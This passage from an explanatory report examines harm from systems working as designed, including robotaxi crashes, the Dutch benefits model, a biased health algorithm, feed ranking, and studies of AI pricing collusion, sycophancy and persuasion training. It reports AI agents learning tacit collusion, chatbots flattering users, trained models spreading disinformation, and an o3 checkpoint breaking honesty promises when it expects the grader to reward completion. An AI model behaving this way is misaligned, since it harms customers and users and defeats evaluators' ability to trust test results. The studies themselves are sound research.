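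The pull-over worked as designed, but Cruise's design allowed the car to drive away after a side impact with a person, relying on its own estimate of where that person was. When choosing how to stop, the system treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person, so recognising the pedestrian more reliably would not have prevented the manoeuvre. In Leveson's terms, the controller had a wrong process model and no constraint that would have made the error harmless.

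Most of the penalties concerned what Cruise said afterwards. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff played, or tried to play, a full video in those briefings, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of them. Cruise did not point out the dragging to its regulators.

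The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. Cruise's later admission that it submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation casts doubt on that conclusion. The company agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Smith (2024) had already pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

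The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise amended four of them. The company also recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. San Francisco police considered the Nissan's driver, who had fled, most at fault for the original collision. They also cited the injured pedestrian for a traffic violation.

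### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. For years it wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters and demanded the money back.

In 2013 the authority introduced a risk-scoring model trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application on how likely it was to be incorrect, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the officials saw a high score without the reasons for it.

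Three inquiries examined different aspects of the scandal. A parliamentary committee investigated how the state had come to treat parents this way. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, parliament, tax officials and the administrative courts. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that officials had handled nationality unlawfully and that using citizenship as a risk indicator was discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept records of dual nationality for about 1.4 million people, although dual nationality has no bearing on eligibility. Amnesty examined the case as a human rights matter and argued that discrimination was part of the model's design.

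The financial damage came mainly from an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a parent had €10,000 of childcare costs, received an €8,000 benefit and could prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. If the benefit covered 80% of the €9,800 in proven costs, the parent would be entitled to €7,840 and owe €160. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed the whole €8,000.

Another invented example separates the harm caused by the model from the harm caused by the rule. Suppose 10% of applications have a small gap like this, among citizens and non-citizens alike. If the scores lead officials to check 2% of citizens and 6% of non-citizens, then 2 in every 1,000 citizens and 6 in every 1,000 non-citizens lose a year's benefit. Removing citizenship from the model could make those rates equal, but people selected for a check who had the gap would still lose a year's benefit. Changing the rule would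 reduce each debt to €160, but non-citizens would still be checked at three times the rate of citizens.

Some families were in trouble for reasons unrelated to the model. A fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers, including about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The law also gave officials a choice. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, but in October 2019 it decided that the same law allowed a proportionate reduction.

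The case that the system worked as designed is stronger for this model than for the other two, because officials chose citizenship as an input and the model used it. Whether it found the right applications depends on what officials had marked as incorrect in the past. If they had marked applications down for a missing signature, the model would have learned to look for missing signatures as well as fraud. The data protection ruling shows that a system can follow its design exactly even when the design breaks the law.

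Parents bore most of the consequences. Many ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused payment plans to those they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. The government, which had promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors declined that month to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. In December 2021 the Data Protection Authority, another public body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which was paid with taxpayers' money.

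### What case reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome, which makes some warnings look clearer than they were at the time. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran a simulation with newer software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. But its engineers had changed that software because of the crash, so the result is weak evidence that the car would brake in time for a different unusual pedestrian. A remedy's drawbacks are also easy to miss. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

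Inquiries also tend to follow deaths and political crises. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash that involved its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Tempe crash alone would give a very different idea of how these cars usually crashed. Harm spread thinly across many people, such as the harm to the 500 patients missed in the screening example, may never prompt an inquiry.

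A single case can't establish an injury rate. The San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. One injury in five million miles is compatible with a rate anywhere from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million (a 95% interval, if injuries occur independently at a constant rate). Even that range is unreliable, because people calculated it only after the crash. Companies with far more driverless miles, such as Waymo, offer a better basis for estimates.

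An inquiry's remit also affects what it concludes. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. But "probable cause" sounds like a verdict, and NHPR reported the NTSB's finding alongside Vasquez's sentence as the "main cause" of the crash. The order of the causes is partly a judgement. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said "automation complacency" also applied to Uber's managers, because they had dropped the second crew member when the tests seemed to be going well.

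Company inquiries are narrower in scope. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators who said that Cruise had withheld information from them, and it did not assess the safety of the cars. Exponent did, but it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and Cruise redacted much of the technical detail before publication. The Dutch parliamentary committee had more power because it could question ministers and officials under oath, but it could not punish them.

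## What measurements of deployed systems show

If hospital software fails to flag a patient who needs extra care, her file shows only an ordinary score. She can't know that healthier people got the same score, so nobody investigates. An auditor can still find the harm by collecting a system's outputs for thousands of people, linking them to those people's later outcomes, and comparing groups.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

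Many US hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses "care management", which includes dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Each place is expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used products. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum.

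The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims from the previous year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

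A doctor would struggle to notice this gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of conditions among patients with the same score roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5. When a doctor compares one Black and one White patient with the same score, the White patient would have more conditions nearly 40% of the time. An auditor comparing 300 of each would find an average gap between 0.6 and 1.4 conditions in 95% of such comparisons.

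The auditor also has to compare the right thing. Two other sensible checks would have found little wrong (the first row below is a calculation from the study's figures):

| Check | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share at or above the 97th percentile | about 4.5% | about 2.8% |
| Average cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

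The software gave Black patients high scores less often than their illnesses warranted. It still gave them high scores more often than other patients, which is why it seems to favour them on the first check.

The cause was the cost proxy that Kroll and colleagues criticise. Optum had trained the software to predict costs, which it did accurately for both groups, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. The software did not use race as an input, but the bias came in through the costs. Kroll and colleagues add that the developers missed this even though they were explicitly worried about bias.

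Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that closing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. It did not swap in sicker White patients from below the cut-off, so the 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast. When they trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under a model that predicted total costs and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions.

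Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### What happened to the algorithm

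The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, but he did not name them.

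UnitedHealth's reply is correct if "designed" means trained to predict costs. But hospitals were buying the software to find patients with complex health needs. Obermeyer told the senators that many developers describe a cost predictor as a predictor of "health needs", and he wants public insurance programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers say plainly what the output is. If the software had been labelled as a cost predictor, it would have met its specification, and a hospital that used costs as a measure of need would have borne more of the responsibility.

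Even a comparison of two large groups can miss errors within each group. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examines the same kind of score on synthetic patient data and reports that it is too high for some subgroups of patients and too low for others. These errors offset each other, so the average error looks smaller than the error in either kind of subgroup.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

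In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a post for two minutes. That February, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

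The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranked tweet would be angrier than a randomly chosen chronological one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations, which would raise that figure to about 70%. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the opposing political side (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17).

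Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they preferred the ranked tweets very slightly (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they preferred the chronological political tweets to the ranked ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so people's behaviour favoured the ranking despite their stated preference about political tweets.

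In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to express values those people held (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

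People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with. Their replies reflected their values less closely, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post could be shown more posts they disagree with. This explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test.

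The ranking did what its designers built it to do. It is less clear how much harm it did. Feeling angry at a tweet is a much smaller thing than missing out on medical care, and Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. (Courts hearing claims against social media companies need evidence about particular users, which these averages can't supply.)

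Giving people what they ask for also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by stated preference, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. However, the study had only about twenty tweets per person to re-sort, and a platform could choose from far more.

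### A safer average with dangerous exceptions

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five US metropolitan areas without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. They were in 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95%.

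The figures also imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, since 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction. For serious crashes, they imply about three where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small number, the size of that reduction is uncertain, but it is large even at the low end of the 95% interval, which runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

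These are Waymo's own figures, and they include crashes regardless of fault. Quartz (2026) reports that research on Waymo's safety has passed peer review and that the company sends its crash data to federal authorities. It also cites analysts who caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Its driverless cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*,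 2026). The California ban remains until the company corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Waymo's good overall record is compatible with the ban. If one in 10,000 of its 270 million miles ran through freeway work zones, that would be 27,000 miles, over which human drivers would have about 0.1 injury crashes. If Waymo's cars were 50 times as dangerous there, they would have about five. Five more crashes would change the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 81.5%, too small a difference to notice in the headline figure. The regulator acted on the hazard without waiting for the harm to show up in the average.

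### Whether a better average excuses an injury

If the figures are right, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would injure more people, which is a strong reason to allow the cars. But it's a poor answer to someone hit by a Waymo car that drove into a work zone. Her complaint is that the company could have prevented this crash, and the 841 crashes avoided have no bearing on whether it could. A company with a good overall safety record still has to answer for a crash it could have prevented.

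A system's average safety record matters more when the feature that makes it safer also caused the injury. Suppose cautious braking prevents a hundred collisions and causes two rear-end collisions. Softening the braking to prevent those two would hurt more people overall, so a driver injured in one of them has less reason to call the design careless, but may still have a claim to compensation.

It also matters who gets the benefit. The 82% reduction does not seem to have helped passengers at the expense of pedestrians, since crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93% in the data through March 2026 that Quartz describes. With the hospital algorithm, the distribution was the problem, and no improvement in its overall accuracy at predicting costs would have fixed it.

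### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many systems, but they are poorly suited to finding harm spread thinly across many people. The AI Incident Database lists the racial bias in Optum's algorithm as a single incident, although tools of this type score roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. It also cannot list the 841 crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. The number of entries therefore reflects what people noticed and reported, and it cannot be converted into a rate without a denominator, which the database lacks.

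Classifying harms by cause is also difficult. For *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) started with more than 800 cases in a repository that journalists help compile and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a technology billed as AI or data-driven caused harm by failing. Their ten subcategories mix cause with intent. "Failure under adversarial attacks" requires someone who wants the system to fail and "falsified capabilities" covers sellers who lie, while "robustness issues" can arise without any bad intent. "Design failures" include choosing the wrong target for a model to predict, so a system that does exactly what its training rewarded can count as a failure.

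The split between the 283 cases and the rest therefore doesn't separate malfunctions from harm in normal operation. The 2026 count by Allmendinger and colleagues has the same limitation. Official categories don't help much, because the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) classifies "product functionality issues" as malfunctions, including cases where people misunderstand what a product can do. To separate the two kinds of harm, someone coding the cases would need to know what the developer had specified, which news reports rarely include.

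### The objection that many systems do not work

Raji and colleagues think that researchers and policymakers too readily assume that AI products work. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. Idaho built a formula to set disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors, and some people's allowances fell sharply. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in 58,459 English exams and classified 97% of them as suspicious. The Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the method.

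Raji and colleagues argue that in such cases regulators have little need to balance costs and benefits, as they would for a product that works, because a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. Consumer protection law already covers false claims about products, and regulators can enforce it without settling what fairness or alignment requires. Raji and colleagues also complain that auditors of hiring tools check whether the tools select enough people from each group but rarely check whether they can identify good workers.

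Raji and colleagues make a good objection to starting with ethics when nobody has shown that a product works. Their argument is weaker as a general claim about deployed AI. They selected cases of failure, so their collection, which ends in 2021, can't show how often AI products fail. Driving is a hard job, and Waymo's cars now do it better than most people.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Their examples of dysfunction include a hospital algorithm whose errors fall mainly on Black and poorer patients, which fits the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They can reasonably call it broken, since it did not find the sickest patients. But the repair is different from Idaho's, where officials could have found the problem by checking the data against the formula's own requirements. Checking Optum's software against its training target would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake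 was in the target.

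## What controlled experiments show about harm from successful optimisation

Epstein and colleagues had a plausible explanation for why X showed people posts that clashed with their values, but they could not test it on a system they did not control. In a controlled experiment, researchers give a system an objective, let it succeed, and measure a harm that the objective left out. They compare the result with a control, usually the same system with a different objective or without the extra training. If the first system causes more harm and nothing else differs, the optimisation caused the increase.

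### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Suppose two firms sell similar products and set their prices in repeated rounds. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm can earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge more. Economists call it collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding each other for high prices and punishing price cuts.

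Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated such a market and let a Q-learning algorithm set each firm's price. Q-learning, an old and simple form of trial and error, keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price the firm could charge, given what both firms charged in the last round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round the algorithm adjusts one entry towards the profit it has just earned plus the discounted value of its best next move. It starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate.

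Each algorithm was set to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The algorithms could not communicate, had no knowledge of the market and were not instructed to collude. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, their profits ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the algorithms learned and how much they experimented. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

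To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. Suppose both firms charge 1.78 for a product that costs 1 to make. By the study's demand formula, each earns about 32.3 per 100 potential customers. A firm that drops its price to 1.60 earns about 35.5 in that round, a gain of about 3, because it takes customers from its rival. In the experiment, the rival typically cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next round. With both firms near that price, each earns about 25 in that round, about 7 less than before the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

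The comparison conditions support this explanation. Algorithms with no memory, which can't punish anyone, priced close to the competitive level. When Calvano and colleagues made the algorithms short-sighted, so that a profit in the next round counted for only 35% as much as a profit now, the figure fell from 85% to 16%. (Up to 12% could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the list.) The algorithms were also good at maximising profit, an objective that didn't include the customers who paid the high prices. In about half of the sessions neither algorithm could have done better against the other, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of their potential profit.

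The main objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that most such experiments use Q-learning, and that there is no evidence that real pricing software commonly does. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) partly answers the objection about speed. It tests more advanced algorithms in the same simplified market, and in some runs they learned to collude much faster.

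### Language models that set prices

A large language model does not need such a training period, because it already has general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 into almost the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions made the user's long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY". They did not mention collusion, price wars, or the fact that its competitor was a computer.

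The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the "profit prompt" they repeated the goal of making money, and in the "undercutting prompt" they pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. With the undercutting prompt, the agents charged 1.69 on average, 15% above the competitive price. With the profit prompt, they charged more and earned close to the monopoly profit. A firm could easily choose either wording without realising that it affects what customers pay.

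Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore had only a small effect on prices. Punishment also looks milder than with Q-learning. Under the profit prompt, a competitor's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the agent in the next round. Concern about price wars is therefore only part of the explanation, as the researchers say.

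In February 2026 they repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, still 22% above the competitive level. On Calvano and colleagues' scale, the agents' profits were about 43% of the way to monopoly, compared with about 55% for GPT-4 under the undercutting prompt.

Competition might lower prices somewhat. When one firm used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, the undercutting firm earned more, which gives firms a reason to switch. But prices stayed above the competitive level even when both firms used the undercutting prompt.

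It is hard to say who should be held responsible for such prices. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant who asks the model whether it would collude. When they asked ChatGPT, the answer was no. Several such merchants could all act in good faith and still overcharge their customers. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices that arise without communication are generally lawful, and tests that look for punishment can miss some of them. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, US Justice Department official Daniel Glad took a stricter view of companies' duties: "'The model did it' is not compliance." Because these experiments are public, a firm that lets a learning system set its prices can at least foresee the risk.

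### Chatbots trained for approval

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. They seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests also looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update, giving the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns.

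The A/B test was badly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training. A model that learned to win approval would do well in both training and the test. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had no test to enforce this. It has since promised to hold back releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

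OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback and memory, so its account doesn't show which change was responsible. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) changed only the warmth of the replies. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. Then they trained five models on the result and compared each with its original version.

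The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the "+10 to +30" in the paper's summary. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user also expressed an emotion.

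To check whether any extra training would have damaged the models, the researchers trained two of them on the same conversations but with cold, concise replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models kept nearly all their general knowledge and mathematical ability, with one exception among the smallest models, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. The training did make the models warmer, and a developer who ran only those standard checks would have concluded that it had worked.

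Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how flattery affects the people who receive it. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran two randomised experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about an invented conflict and either a flattering or a critical AI reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Participants rated their willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising, on a seven-point scale. Flattery lowered their ratings by 28% in the invented conflicts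 and by 10%, or half a point, in the real ones. It also made people more certain that they were right, but they rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again.

That last result is relevant to OpenAI's mistake because, if people prefer flattering answers, training on their ratings will reward flattery even if users don't ask for it and developers don't want it.

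The size of the harm is less clear. Both groups received advice from an AI, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have owed no apology, and encouraging them to stand firm would not have harmed them.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

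A company could also train a model directly on the outputs that win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of texts, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In one version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

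They compared each trained model with its original version. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, where an extra win rate of 5 means that the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original:

| Task | Model | Extra win rate (points) | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
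| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention it. In another, a post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the news article had "at least 78". These texts broke the prompts' written instruction to stay truthful, but the training rewarded only winning, and the models got better at winning.

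The paper's summary makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 in a test set of 1,024 products, and repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches varied by more than that. The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger, with about 49 false posts instead of 17.

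Deception can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. The trained model won about 6 more contests per hundred but made only about 0.3 more misleading pitches per hundred. A company could probably reject the misleading pitches and keep nearly all of the gain, which makes it harder to excuse a company that doesn't check for them.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still increased on average, but disinformation in the election task did not.

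### Learning what the grader rewards

In all these cases, training might teach a model a particular bad habit, such as flattery. It might also teach the model, more generally, to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this more general behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training.

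Researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Late in the training run, the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

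The growing gap suggests that training made the model more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader, though the trend appeared only on some tasks. This could happen without any failure in training, because following the grader is a good way to score well. It is also a problem for testing, since a model that is honest because it expects a reward for honesty can pass a test and behave differently where it expects none.

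### From a measured tendency to an injury

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, and simulated customers can't return a product that was falsely described. El and Zou accept that real audiences might punish false claims and so reduce the harm. They also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms the gain in persuasion but doesn't show harm, because participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and none of them lost money.

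Some evidence on pricing comes from outside the laboratory. *Learning to Charge More* cites a finding that pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station, as one would expect if the software weakened competition. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Neither finding shows that the software learned to collude as Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did, and firms that buy such software may differ from the rest in other ways.

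For chatbots the distance is greater. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended after a short exchange, and an intention to apologise is not an apology. Months of daily use could make the effect stronger, or people could learn to discount the flattery. (The lawsuits over ChatGPT raise the harder question of what it did to one particular person.)

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the error rate, but not how often people act on a wrong answer or how often that injures them. Without those two rates, estimates of injuries can vary widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people ask a warm model a million medical questions, and its error rate is 8.6 percentage points higher than the original's, as on the exam questions. That makes 86,000 extra wrong answers. If one in ten leads someone to act, and one in a hundred of those actions causes an injury, 86 people get hurt.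 If the fractions are one in a hundred and one in a thousand, the expected number is less than one.

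## Safety engineering methods and tests of how well they work

Engineers can't measure the injuries a product causes before people use it, but they can search its design for ways it could lead to a loss. This search is called hazard analysis. Engineers developed the oldest methods for machines whose parts break, and these methods can overlook hazards in a system that works as designed.

### Why common methods miss these hazards

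Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s. An analyst takes each part of a system, or each step of a process, and asks how it could fail and what would follow. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) explains that the analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiplies the three scores. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 3 gets a "risk priority number" of 54. The multiplication can mislead, because a rare but fatal failure (10 × 1 × 5) gets the same number as a common one that annoys people (2 × 5 × 5).

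Suppose a hospital uses software that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An analyst using FMEA would probably think of a crashed server or a missing lab result, but could easily overlook the possibility that a doctor ignores a correct warning after a day of false ones, because no part has failed. The *STPA Primer* attributes this weakness to the older methods' basis in reliability theory.

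Reliability testing would not reveal this hazard either. If the hospital's alert threshold causes too many warnings on the ward, a more reliable system will only produce them more consistently.

Alignment training brings a model's behaviour closer to what its developers or users intend, but what they intend may be unsafe. A hospital might want an alert for every patient who could have sepsis, and a model that did this perfectly would exhaust the doctors. A model aligned with the patients' interests, and not just the literal request, could help by noticing that doctors had stopped responding and sending fewer alerts. A capable model may well spot hazards that people miss. But it would need to know how busy the ward was, and the hospital would have to let it withhold alerts, which creates a new hazard. Kroll and colleagues make the general point by classing alignment as a property of one component.

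### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas built on STAMP, her model of accidents as failures of control. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, includes flawed assumptions, missing requirements and human confusion among the causes it can reveal. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

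1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
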